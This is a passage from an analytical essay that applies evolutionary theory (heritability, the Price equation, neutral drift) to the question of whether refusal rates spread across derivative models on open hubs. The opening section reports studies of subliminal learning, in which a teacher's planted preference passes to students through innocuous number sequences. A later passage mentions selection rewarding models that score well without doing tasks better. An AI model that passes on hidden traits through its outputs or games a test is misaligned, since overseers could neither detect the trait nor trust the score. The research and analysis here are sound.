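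The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Students named the cat 3% of the time when all their weights could change, and 87% of the time when they learned through the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of adapters, strongest at intermediate sizes and often absent when the opening instructions differ between training and testing. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter, however, smaller adapters consistently transmitted the preference more strongly. The sensitivity to instructions remains a reason to doubt that such traits would appear reliably in ordinary use.

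Relatedness between teacher and student matters even more. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied small models that differ in known ways. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a control group, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both their initial weights and the order of their original training data, 19% of students beat every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that an ability can pass in a similar way. Training on a teacher's answers to general instructions improved a student's accuracy at counting letters by 16.8 points when the two had the same base model. A student from another family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

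Hidden transmission is therefore strongest between models that a family tree already shows as relatives. If one fine-tune of a base model learns from another's output, the two will look like siblings that happen to be unusually similar. Ordinary imitation of visible answers can make even unrelated models alike. It is probably the larger effect on a hub, since the subliminal experiments used teachers with a deliberately planted trait. A study of refusal should record which models wrote the training data and, where possible, treat them as additional parents.

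### Estimating heritability

Once a study has its pairs, it can estimate heritability as biologists often do, by regressing offspring on parents. The researcher measures the refusal rate of each parent and derivative, plots the pairs and fits a straight line:

derivative's rate = a + b × parent's rate + chance

The slope b is the covariance of the parents' and derivatives' rates divided by the variance of the parents' rates. When each derivative has one parent, the slope is the heritability. A slope of 1 means that a ten-point difference between two parents predicts a ten-point difference between their derivatives, while a slope of 0 means that a parent's rate does not help predict its derivative's rate.

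In the earlier example of 100 models, every derivative kept its parent's refusal rate, and the average fell from 50% to 30%. Suppose instead that the derivatives of models at 90% average 70% and those of models at 10% average 30%. An 80-point gap between parents has become a 40-point gap, so b is 0.5. With the same numbers of offspring, the new average is 40%. Selection was just as strong, but half its effect disappeared because heredity was weaker. (The Price equation puts this relation between fitness and heredity in a general form.)

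The slope measures how much of the difference between parents persists in their derivatives. If parents with refusal rates of 90% and 50% have derivatives with rates of 75% and 35%, the slope is 1, and the 15-point drop appears in the constant a. A trait can therefore be perfectly heritable even if makers change it in every generation.

The natural predictor for a merge is the average of its parents' rates, weighted by the proportions the maker used. An equal merge of models at 90% and 10% is predicted to start at 50%. Using just one parent would be misleading. If the two parents are unrelated and their rates vary equally, the slope on one parent is only half the slope on their average, because the other parent supplies half the inheritance.

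Errors in measuring the parents also flatten the slope. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from two base models. Their safety scores changed, often substantially, with the randomness in how a model picks its words. Suppose the parents' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variances are 400 and 100, so a true slope of 1 would appear as 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. Repeating the test on each model and averaging the results reduces this bias.

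### Shared uploaders and templates

Another error can make heritability look too high. Suppose one uploader always trains on a dataset full of refusals, so that every model ends up with a refusal rate near 80%, while another always removes refusals and ends up near 10%. If each builds new models on their own older ones, derivatives will have about the same refusal rate as their parents, and the slope will be close to 1. Yet the starting weights had no effect, because each uploader would have reached the same result from any model.

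Biologists have the same difficulty when parents provide a home as well as genes. They can separate the two influences by studying offspring that grew up in different homes. On a hub, researchers can likewise compare derivatives that different uploaders made from the same parent. Suppose ten unrelated uploaders each fine-tune model X and model Y, and X's derivatives average 70% while Y's average 40%. If only the uploaders' habits mattered, the two averages would differ only by chance, so a reliable gap must come from the parents.

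The calculation treats each derivative's rate as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the parent, an effect of the uploader and chance. Two derivatives of the same parent by different uploaders share only the parent's effect, so the covariance between them estimates the variance due to parents. If derivatives' rates have a variance of 400 and the covariance is 100, differences between parents account for a quarter of the variance. If parents' rates vary as much as derivatives' do, a slope of 0.5 would give the same result, because the slope applies once to each sibling and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

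The correction is incomplete if the uploaders are not independent. Several may follow the same tutorial or train on the same public dataset. Uploaders also choose their parent models, so people who want few refusals may all start from Y and then train its derivatives to refuse less. Comparing uploaders who used different datasets helps with the first problem, but dealing with the choice of parents requires an experiment in which researchers assign the parent models.

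Templates can cause a similar false resemblance in documentation, because two model cards may be almost identical when the same software wrote them. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derivatives' model cards contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

### What 1.86 million models show

Laufer and colleagues treated the text of each model's metadata, such as its licence, task and languages, like DNA. They scored two models as similar when their metadata contained the same terms, giving rare terms more weight. Pairs of models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, as expected if models inherit traits.

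They also counted how often individual traits changed. Among 320,065 links between a parent and a derivative, the licence differed in 14.98%. The task, such as translating or classifying text, changed in 23%. Most derivatives therefore keep their parent's licence and task, but these rates are not heritabilities, because some parents and derivatives would match by chance. For example, if half of all models had the same licence, two unrelated models would both have it a quarter of the time.

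The changes followed clear patterns. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the common licences in which 84% of changes went the same way, mostly from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. They also found an order for tasks in which 95% of changes went the same way. Fine-tunes also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, with a marked shift towards English.

The most surprising result was that two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent. Random copying errors would make siblings less similar to each other than to the parent, because each would change independently.

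To see why the result points to directed change, suppose a parent has the value P for some trait and each derivative has the value P + d + e. Here d is a shift common to all derivatives, and e is random noise, independent for each derivative, with mean zero and variance s².

- A derivative differs from its parent by d + e. The average square of this difference is d² + s².
- Two siblings differ by e₁ − e₂, since both P and d cancel out. The average square of this difference is 2s².

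Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent when 2s² is less than d² + s², which simplifies to d² > s², so the common shift (d) must be larger than the typical random change (s). For example, suppose a parent refuses 80% of requests and the random changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. With no common shift, the average squared distance is 100 between parent and derivative and 200 between siblings. If makers also lower refusals by 20 points on average, the distances become 500 and 200. The same logic applies to the similarity score that Laufer and colleagues used, which is not a squared distance but also measures how far two lists of numbers diverge.

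Makers may not have intended the common shift. If a popular tool adds the same tags to every model it produces, all its users' derivatives will move away from their parents in the same direction. Comparing siblings that different uploaders made with different tools would help show how much of the shift comes from the tools.

Unpublished failures can produce the same pattern. Suppose there is no common shift and each attempt at fine-tuning changes the refusal rate at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Makers want fewer refusals, so they upload only the attempts that refuse less than the parent and delete the rest. The published derivatives then average about 16 points below the parent. The average squared distance between parent and derivative is 400, but between published siblings it is only about 290. Siblings are closer even though nobody directed the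 changes, because the makers selected among the attempts before uploading any to the hub.

That explanation is unlikely for licences, because an uploader states one rather than trying several at random. It is more plausible for behaviour, because a maker may train many versions and publish the best. Laufer and colleagues measured metadata, so their result does not show which process dominates for traits such as refusal.

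The sibling result also depends heavily on the largest families. A parent with 500 fine-tunes contributes 124,750 sibling pairs, while a parent with two contributes one. Laufer and colleagues sampled in proportion to these numbers. The hub had about 120 million sibling pairs but only 191,072 parent–derivative pairs among fine-tunes. Their finding therefore mostly describes the derivatives of a few very popular models, and weighting each parent equally might change the result.

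### Vision and the problem of founders

Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same dataset to follow a single trait, the ability to work with both images and text. Of 1,526 fine-tunes of vision-language models, 1,005 (65.9%) carried a vision-language label, compared with 50 (0.218%) of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-generation models.

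For a trait that a model either has or lacks, the regression slope is the difference between these two shares. It comes to about 0.66, which would be a high heritability for many traits in animals. But the labels are imperfect. Cebrian also found 14 vision-language models among 10,487 quantizations of text models, a rate of 0.133%. Lowering a model's numerical precision cannot add vision, so those 14 are probably labelling errors. Some of the 50 apparent conversions may be errors too, and some of the fine-tunes that seem to have lost vision may only have a different task label.

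Cebrian concludes that vision enters the major model families through rare founders and then spreads among their descendants. One document-reading model, donut-base, was the parent in 28.2% of the recorded links between vision-language models and their vision-language fine-tunes, and the top three founders accounted for 48.9%. Because so many derivatives share so few founders, the 65.9% is less certain than it would be with 1,526 independent cases.

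The missing parents affect this conclusion even more. About 60% of vision-language models have no recorded parent, so they look like new founders. Cebrian notes that many vision-language models reuse a text model as their language component. If a maker attaches an image encoder to an existing text model but does not name that model, the data show no ancestor. Cebrian acknowledges that such gaps inflate the number of founders and hide some transfers from text models. The 0.218% therefore describes recorded routine fine-tuning, not how often vision models inherit from text models.

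Vision is also a favourable case for heredity. Adding it usually requires new components and a large set of images, so a text model seldom gains it by accident. Refusal needs no new components, and a maker can change it with further training on text, so the fact that vision persists is only weak evidence that refusal does.

### Evidence from behaviour

Studies of behaviour are more relevant to the question. Horwitz and colleagues studied a family of 17,500 models descended from Mistral-7B. Only 300 of them had a score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averaging the scores of a model's nearest relatives predicted its score surprisingly well. This suggests that some behaviour runs in families, but relatives often share uploaders and datasets as well as weights.

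Refusal also seems to run in families, though models in a family don't always inherit weights from one another. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found refusal more stable within families than between them. For instance, the rate of unnecessary refusals on one test rose only from 6.62% for Llama 2 to 8.61% for Llama 3.1. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 from scratch, so it did not inherit Llama 2's weights. The similarity more likely comes from Meta's data and methods, which is the shared-uploader problem on a large scale.

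In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the influence of the base model from that of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, repeating each combination three times. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The models' biases grouped mainly by base model rather than by dataset. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014.

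The same pattern appeared in models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, which makes the result more relevant to a hub. The experiment is good evidence that derivatives inherit behaviour through their weights, since its design breaks the usual link between a model and its training data. The grouping was loose, though, and each comparison involved only two base models. Cognitive biases are also side effects that few makers try to change, whereas many set out to change refusals. A similar experiment on refusal would have to include more base models, as well as datasets that makers use to strengthen or remove it.

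## Measuring fitness and separating selection from chance and design

Besides heredity, selection requires that parents with different traits leave different numbers of derivatives, by more than chance would explain. Fitness is the expected number of derivatives, which researchers can't observe directly, so they estimate it from a hub's records of downloads, likes, derivatives, and how long a lineage keeps producing new models.

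### Four measures of success

A "download" may not include the model's weights. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts requests for certain files, by default a small configuration file that describes the model. It even counts requests that only check the file's details without fetching it.

Automated downloads can keep an obsolete model's count high. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests keep downloading a small model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses. To reduce such noise, they count a download only if it happens within a year of the model's creation. This measures current interest better, but it hides which models people go on using after the first year.

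Download counts can also be too low. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, notes that a company can download a model once and then run it on a large scale. Model size also distorts comparisons, because small models are cheap to run and popular in automated tests. The report therefore divides a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. By May 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, little more than twice the 16 million of the larger DeepSeek V3.2. Six months after its release, gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 on the adjusted scale, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1.

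Even a model's all-time download total can fall. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a developer reported that the total for Qwen3.5-4B had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. A maintainer replied that this was a known issue. When the total falls, estimating daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next would give negative numbers.

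Likes are mostly free of automated traffic, but few models have more than one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, started with 967,002 models that were at least six months old and not trivially small. Only 66,909 of them, about 7%, had two or more likes, and among those the rank correlation between likes and downloads was 0.36. Quantizations account for part of the disagreement. They made up 14.7% of the most-liked tenth and 31.1% of the least-liked four-fifths, but their share barely differed between the corresponding groups ranked by downloads. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download a quantization to use a model they already know, without necessarily liking the copy.

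The number of derivatives is the measure closest to the definition of fitness, but missing parent links leave gaps in the count and spam can inflate it. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude copies merely converted to run on personal computers, yet a burst of spam in June 2024 still got through. Older models have also had more time to accumulate derivatives, so a fair comparison counts those each model gains in a fixed period after release, such as a year.

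Counting only the first generation of descendants can still mislead. Suppose model A has 40 fine-tunes that nobody builds on, while model B has four fine-tunes with 15 derivatives each. A leads by ten to one in the first generation, but after two generations B has 64 descendants and A still has 40. Persistence of the lineage captures this difference if it means that people are still making new derivatives somewhere in the lineage after, say, two years. It isn't enough that the files still exist, because unused models usually stay on the server.

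A model family can keep producing new derivatives after its use has declined, as Meta's Llama did. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for its ten most used open models. Llama's share of the text those ten processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, when no Llama model was still in the top ten. Yet Llama models remained the parents of about 10% of new derivatives into early 2026. If Llama models had an unusual refusal rate, that trait could have kept spreading to new models long after OpenRouter's users had moved to other families.

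For the question of refusal, the best single measure of fitness is probably the number of derivatives a model has in its first year, with the second generation as a check. Downloads and likes are more useful as signs of how visible the model was, which could be another explanation for its success.

### Fitness as an expected number

Measuring fitness by counting offspring raises an old objection to Darwin's theory. If the fittest individuals are by definition those that leave the most offspring, "survival of the fittest" means only that the individuals with the most offspring have the most offspring. Likewise, an analyst who calls a model fit because it has 500 derivatives cannot then use its fitness to explain why it has them.

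The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty gave an influential reply in 1979, known as the propensity interpretation. On their view, fitness is a disposition. It is the number of offspring an individual can be expected to leave given its traits and environment, and the actual number may differ, just as a fair coin may land heads seven times out of ten. In a standard example, two identical twins are equally fit, but by chance lightning kills one, while the other has a large family.

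The reply removes the circularity in principle, but in practice researchers also have to estimate the expected number from something other than the outcome they want to explain. They can average over many models that share a trait, so that good and bad luck tend to cancel out, or they can make a prediction from the trait and test it on models released later.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, fitted a number they call "relative fitness" to the records of base models on the hub. They borrowed the method from research on how scientific papers gain citations. Their formula for the number of fine-tunes a base model has after t months is:

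c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

Here λ is the relative fitness, μ governs how soon interest peaks, and σ governs how long it lasts. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and m is a scaling constant, set to 1. The formula implies that a model gains fine-tunes at a rate proportional to the product of λ, the number it already has plus one, and an ageing factor that rises and then fades.

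As time passes, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches e^λ − 1. A λ of 3 means about 19 fine-tunes eventually, and a λ of 5 means about 147. λ therefore measures eventual success, inferred from success so far. It can support testable forecasts, so it is not empty. But no trait of the model appears in the formula, so a high λ cannot show that a low refusal rate, or any other trait, caused the model's success.

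The fitted values are also hard to take literally. Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve suits most models, but among the 50 with the most fine-tunes, the fitting failed for ten, including Llama-3.1-8B, and gave a λ above 30,000 for another ten. Even the λ of 21.2 for Qwen1.5-0.5B implies that the model will eventually have about 1.7 billion fine-tunes, roughly 500 times the number of models of every kind on the hub. A curve with such values can still fit past data well, because an enormous λ can offset a peak impossibly far in the future, but the individual values then mean little.

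A forecast from the same framework was far too high. From 20 days of downloads, Bhandari and colleagues expected DeepSeek-R1 to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million by May 2026, about 16 months after the model's release. Lambert and Brand's outlier filtering could hardly explain a fifty-fold difference.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. It supplies a piece of the formal model that Cowen found missing in Hendrycks's argument. For refusal rates it reads:

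Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

- z is a parent's refusal rate, and Δz̄ is the average rate of all derivatives minus the average rate of all parents.
- w is the number of derivatives a parent has, and w̄ is the average of these numbers.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between the two. It is negative if parents that refuse less have more derivatives. Divided by w̄, it is the part of the change due to selection, in the purely statistical sense of unequal reproduction.
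- Δz is the difference between a parent's own rate and the average rate of its derivatives. E(w × Δz) averages these differences over the parents, giving more weight to parents with more derivatives. Divided by w̄, it is the part due to transmission, that is, to changes between parent and derivative.

Take four parents whose derivatives each refuse 10 percentage points less than the parent did, because their makers trained them that way.

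| Parent | Refusal rate | Number of derivatives | Refusal rate of each derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 2 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.20 | 4 | 0.10 |

The parents' average refusal rate is 2.4 / 4 = 0.60, and their average number of derivatives is 10 / 4 = 2.5. The covariance is the average of each parent's rate times its number of derivatives, minus the product of the two averages. The average of 0.9, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 is 1.2, so the covariance is 1.2 − (2.5 × 0.60) = −0.30. Dividing by the average number of derivatives, 2.5, gives a selection term of −0.12. Every derivative's refusal rate is 0.10 below its parent's, so the transmission term is −0.10. The total change is −0.22, which takes the average from 0.60 to 0.38. Averaging the ten derivatives' rates directly gives the same answer, 3.8 / 10 = 0.38.

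Directed change produced nearly half of the fall, but an observer who saw only the two averages might credit all of it to selection. The same observer could also miss selection entirely. If makers had raised the refusal rate by 0.12 in every derivative, the average would have stayed at 0.60 despite strong selection against refusal.

The equation compares parents with their derivatives, but the parents remain available on a hub. The average over all 14 models in the example is about 0.44, so a yearly census of the whole hub would show a smaller change than a comparison of generations.

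In the example, differences between parents persist in full. Animal breeders, who can rarely count on that, use a simpler formula known as the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the average of the candidates that become parents, weighted by their numbers of offspring, minus the average of all candidates. Here S is −0.12, as before. h² is the heritability, which, when each derivative has a single parent, is the slope of a regression of derivatives' values on their parents' values. R, the response, is the change that reaches the next generation. With a slope of 0.5 and no directed change, R is 0.5 × −0.12 = −0.06, so the average falls only from 0.60 to 0.54.

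The two equations give the same result but account for the loss differently. With a slope of 0.5, the derivatives of A average 0.75 and those of D average 0.40, since each group moves halfway back to the population's average of 0.60. In the Price equation, this movement appears as a transmission term of +0.06, which cancels half of the −0.12. The transmission term therefore combines the changes makers intended with the effects of weak heredity and of any discarding of failed versions before upload, which is selection but leaves no trace on the hub. If makers also lowered every derivative's rate by 0.10, the average would fall to 0.44.

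The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any set of parents and offspring, whatever caused the change. A negative covariance shows that models with fewer refusals tended to have more derivatives. It does not show that refusing less caused the difference, and the simplest alternative explanation is chance.

### What chance can do

Population geneticists and researchers who study culture often start from a neutral model, in which individuals copy one another regardless of the trait being studied. In one version for a model hub, each new maker would pick an existing derivative at random and build on the same parent. A parent with many derivatives would then be more likely to gain another, even though nobody had compared it with the alternatives.

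If two equally good parents start with one derivative each, then after many rounds of such copying, every split of the derivatives between them is equally likely. In half the cases, one parent ends up with at least three times as many as the other. If new base models also arrive occasionally, the process produces a few parents with a huge number of derivatives and many with almost none.

Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models on the hub, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of fine-tunes. Neutral copying also predicts such concentration, so concentration alone does not show that the best models win. A maker may sensibly pick a popular parent because it has more tutorials and better software support. The copying is still neutral with respect to refusal as long as those reasons are unrelated to how often the model refuses.

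Dogs are a good precedent, since people undoubtedly choose them. In 2004 Harold Herzog, Alexander Bentley and Matthew Hahn examined about half a century of puppy registrations with the American Kennel Club. A model of random copying accounted well for the pattern of breed popularity, in which a few breeds were very common and many were rare. *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution*, by Stefano Ghirlanda and colleagues (2013), then tested whether a breed's qualities explained its popularity. Between 1926 and 2005, popularity was generally unrelated to longevity or to behaviour such as aggressiveness, trainability and fearfulness. More popular breeds did tend to have more inherited disorders, but buyers would not have chosen them for that.

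Careful choices by individual makers on a hub would not show that selection for a particular trait explains which model families become common. Similarly, a spaniel breeder may select every litter carefully while the popularity of spaniels rises and falls with fashion.

The success of Alibaba's Qwen family seems harder to explain by chance, but it is a single event, and people discuss Qwen because it won. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen models were the parents of 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Under neutral copying, a family's expected future share equals its present share, so a family that starts at 1% has at most about a 1.4% chance of ever reaching 69%. If a hundred families had started at 1%, however, one of them could have reached the top by luck, and that family would now be the example. Qwen probably did have real advantages, such as good models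 in many sizes, but its success bears on refusal only if refusal was among the reasons for it.

Concentration also makes chance matter more than one would expect from the number of models. Suppose 10,000 derivatives descend from parents that contributed so unequally that chance has the same effect as it would with 25 equal contributors. (This effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each parent's share of the derivatives.) If the parents' refusal rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance differences in which parents get copied will typically move the average by about 30 / √25 = 6 points. A researcher who treated the 10,000 derivatives as independent would expect chance to move it by only 30 / √10,000 = 0.3 points, and would mistake an ordinary 6-point change for overwhelming evidence of selection.

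A shuffling test avoids this error. The researcher keeps each parent's number of derivatives, randomly reassigns the refusal rates among the parents, and recalculates the selection term. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a term chance alone would produce. The example with four parents has only 24 possible arrangements, and only one gives a term as low as −0.12. Even this perfect ordering, in which every drop in refusal comes with an extra derivative, would therefore arise by chance once in 24 times. A convincing study needs many more parents, preferably including many that don't have enormous numbers of derivatives.

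### Matched siblings and randomised displays

Rejecting chance is not enough, because refusal may be correlated with something else that attracts makers. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell popular models from less popular ones using 26 features of a model's page and files, such as the length of its model card, its links to code and papers, and its size. None of the features described how the model behaves. Given one model from the most-downloaded tenth and one from the bottom four-fifths, the classifier identified the more downloaded one about 86% of the time.

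Documentation had the clearest association with popularity. Models popular by downloads had a median of 451 words on their cards, against 234 for unpopular ones. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that in October 2022 fewer than half of the 74,970 models on the hub had a model card, but those with one received 90.5% of downloads. If makers of low-refusing models happen to write better cards, low refusal could appear to help a model spread when the cause was the better card. Popularity may also lead to better cards, since makers have more reason to improve the card of a model that is already popular.

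A matched-sibling test would reduce these problems. The researcher looks for pairs of fine-tunes of the same parent, released at about the same time in the same size and format, with similar model cards at upload and publishers with similar followings. The siblings should perform about equally well on ordinary tasks but differ in refusal rate by, say, 30 percentage points or more. The researcher then counts the derivatives each gains over the next year. Wu and colleagues' classifier lost accuracy when they applied it to a different subject area or type of publisher, so it would be wise to match on those too.

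Siblings should not be matched on some features. If makers learn from the word "uncensored" in a model's name that the model rarely refuses requests, requiring both siblings to have the word would remove the effect under study.

Suppose the test finds 200 pairs in which one sibling has more derivatives than the other. If refusal made no difference, the lower-refusing sibling should have more in about 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations higher and would be strong evidence against chance, provided that most of the pairs came from different families. An early lead gained by luck can still grow within a pair, but luck should favour the higher-refusing sibling as often as the lower-refusing one.

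Matching controls only for differences that someone has recorded. A model may succeed because of an enthusiastic forum post, and people may write more such posts about uncensored models for reasons unrelated to quality. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning visibility at random. Users can sort Hugging Face's listing by downloads or likes, so a model that leads on either count becomes easier to find, which is the kind of feedback expected under neutral copying.

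In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied this feedback in music. They randomly assigned visitors to a website either to a group that saw no download counts or to one of eight "worlds", where visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each of 48 songs. Success was more unequal in the worlds than in the group without counts, and it was hard to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could have almost any level of success.

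A hub could run a similar experiment by giving eight groups of makers separate listings, each with its own rankings and download counts. Every group would start with the same models in random order. If the average refusal rate of the chosen parents, weighted by how many derivatives each has, fell in all eight groups, chance would be a poor explanation. If the rate were equally likely to rise or fall in each group, it would fall in all eight only once in 256 times. If it fell in some groups and rose in others, the changes within each group would look more like drift. The groups would have to be large, and makers who exchanged tips elsewhere would make them less independent.

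The same design could test how makers learn about the trait. The hub would show a measured refusal rate on the pages of randomly chosen models and omit it from the rest. If models that rarely refuse gained derivatives only where the rate was shown, makers would be responding to the published rate. If they gained as many without it, makers must be discovering the behaviour by trying the models or reacting to something else that accompanies it.

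### Dalla Riva's conditions

Even a reliable selection effect in one year would not guarantee that the population keeps moving in the same direction. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, sets out when the mathematics of evolving populations applies to language models. Like Drexler, he distinguishes training from natural selection, but he treats training as a model's development, like an animal's growth, and whole trained models as the individuals that evolve.

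His first two conditions for calling a set of model lineages a Darwinian population are Lewontin's heredity and variation, and he counts shared weights, architecture or training data as inheritance. His third condition is that a lineage's chance of having descendants must increase with its expected success in use, judged by the performance of the whole model. This is stricter than Lewontin's third condition, which would allow success for any reason. It is also the most doubtful condition on a hub, because much may depend on a model's publisher or release date.

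Predicting where such a population is heading takes further assumptions:

- Each model's weights stay fixed while people use and compare it.
- Fitness depends only on performance and not on how common the model already is.
- Each model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness.
- Offspring resemble their parents except for changes that follow a stable pattern of probabilities.
- The next generation depends only on the present one, and the tasks by which people judge models stay roughly the same over the period.

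Copying what is popular conflicts with the second assumption. Dalla Riva thinks mild dependence on popularity may do little harm, but strong dependence can change which models are fittest. It is also doubtful that the tasks are stable. In Lambert and Brand's data, Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023 and Meta's at 44% in August 2024, before Qwen took the lead. When the leading family changes that quickly, a selection effect measured in one year may not hold in the next.

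Dalla Riva is less concerned about directed change. If engineers only find improvements faster than random mutation would, or borrow them from other lineages, the population can reach the same outcome sooner. Directed change becomes a problem when engineers also change what counts as success.

He tested the theory on very small language models trained on code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets. Each member of the population was a training recipe, and the inherited trait was the share of the training text that kept its brackets, from 0 to 1. The fitness test measured whether a trained model predicted correct code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets predicted both about equally well, scoring −0.002. The score rose to 0.46 at a trait value of 0.1 and 0.78 at a value of 1.

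He then let the population reproduce for 25 generations, drawing parents at random but giving fitter recipes a better chance. The average value of the trait rose unevenly from 0.47 to 0.89. In nearly every generation, the selected parents' average was at least as high as the whole population's. He proved that the difference between these two averages equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by average fitness, which is the selection term of the Price equation.

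In a related run, Dalla Riva calculated for each generation the change that selection should produce on average and the spread that the random draw of parents should add. Of the observed changes, 96% fell within the range that should contain 95% of them. This agreement was possible because he knew every model's fitness and had set the rules of reproduction himself, neither of which is true on a hub.

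The experiment therefore shows that selection among trained models can shift an inherited trait step by step when the conditions hold, but it does not measure how strong selection is elsewhere. Dalla Riva describes his assumptions as "more plausible in controlled microgpt populations than in commercial LLM markets" (microgpt is the design of his small models). He also warns that selection can push a trait in the wrong direction if the test rewards a proxy, for instance when models learn to score well without doing the task better.

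His populations count as bred under the criterion of choice, because he designed the test that decided which recipes left descendants. The equations would have been the same if the recipes had competed for computing time with nobody in charge. Matched siblings and shuffling tests can show that models that refuse less multiply faster, and even that refusing less is the reason. But identifying who or what selects them requires evidence about how people and software on the hub choose parent models.

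## Who does the selecting on an open hub

Before a model can leave derivatives, its maker has to publish it, other people have to find it and be able to run it, and somebody has to build on it. At some of these stages people do the selecting, either methodically or unconsciously in Darwin's sense. At others, models drop out because of a condition that nobody set with their traits in mind, such as the amount of memory in a typical graphics card. Such selection can be blind even on a hub where every upload is someone's decision, because the traits it favours spread whether or not people want them to.

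### From upload to offspring

The maker chooses first, by deciding which versions to publish. A company that releases the version closest to its written specification is selecting methodically, while a hobbyist who uploads whichever attempt reads best is selecting unconsciously. Sometimes a customer sets the standard, which is also methodical selection. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the commercial AI service Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from an independent developer and reported a refusal rate of 2.2% for the result.

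The site then affects which models people see. Laufer and colleagues note that each model has a trending score, which Hugging Face defined for ranking models on its pages. If an uncensored model gets a burst of attention, a high rank can bring it more. The ranking can therefore select for or against refusal even if the people who wrote the formula had no view about it, although it probably amplifies users' choices more often than it overrides them.

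Defaults outside the hub may matter more. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has its own library of models. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and found that one model family powered 30% of them. It attributes this mainly to the family being in Ollama's library, which lets developers install it with one command. The developers wanted an uncensored model, but they seem to have chosen which one largely for convenience.

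Benchmarks look like the clearest case of methodical selection, since people write the test before they see the results. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese open models led American ones by less on public benchmarks than in downloads. They reason that a small lead in performance can become a large lead in adoption, because people pick the best available model by default.

This does not seem to hold within model families. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four families and found "hidden gems" in all four. These were models outside the most-downloaded 1% of their family that were in the top 1% for performance and beat every popular relative. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the best popular model solved 83.2% of the mathematics problems tested, while a rarely downloaded fine-tune of the same size solved 96.0%. Some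 of the smaller gaps may be luck, since the best of several hundred models will tend to score a little above its true ability. A gap of nearly 13 points is too large to be luck, though the fine-tune may have trained on similar problems.

More than 90% of the gems had no documentation of the relevant strength, so users had no easy way to find them. In the family of Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model, the two official versions received over 80% of downloads. Benchmarks therefore seem to guide the choice between famous families, whose scores people publish and discuss. Within a family, most users choose the official version without comparing it with the alternatives.

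Users' choice of which models to keep is the hardest stage to observe. Open-weight models run on people's own computers, so their developers cannot see what anyone asks them, as WYSU (2026), a public radio station, points out. Someone who tries five models and keeps one is doing what the owner of the pointers did, except that he bred from the dogs he kept, while most people who keep a model never make another. Their taste affects the next generation only if they leave a like, recommend the model or ask someone to adapt it.

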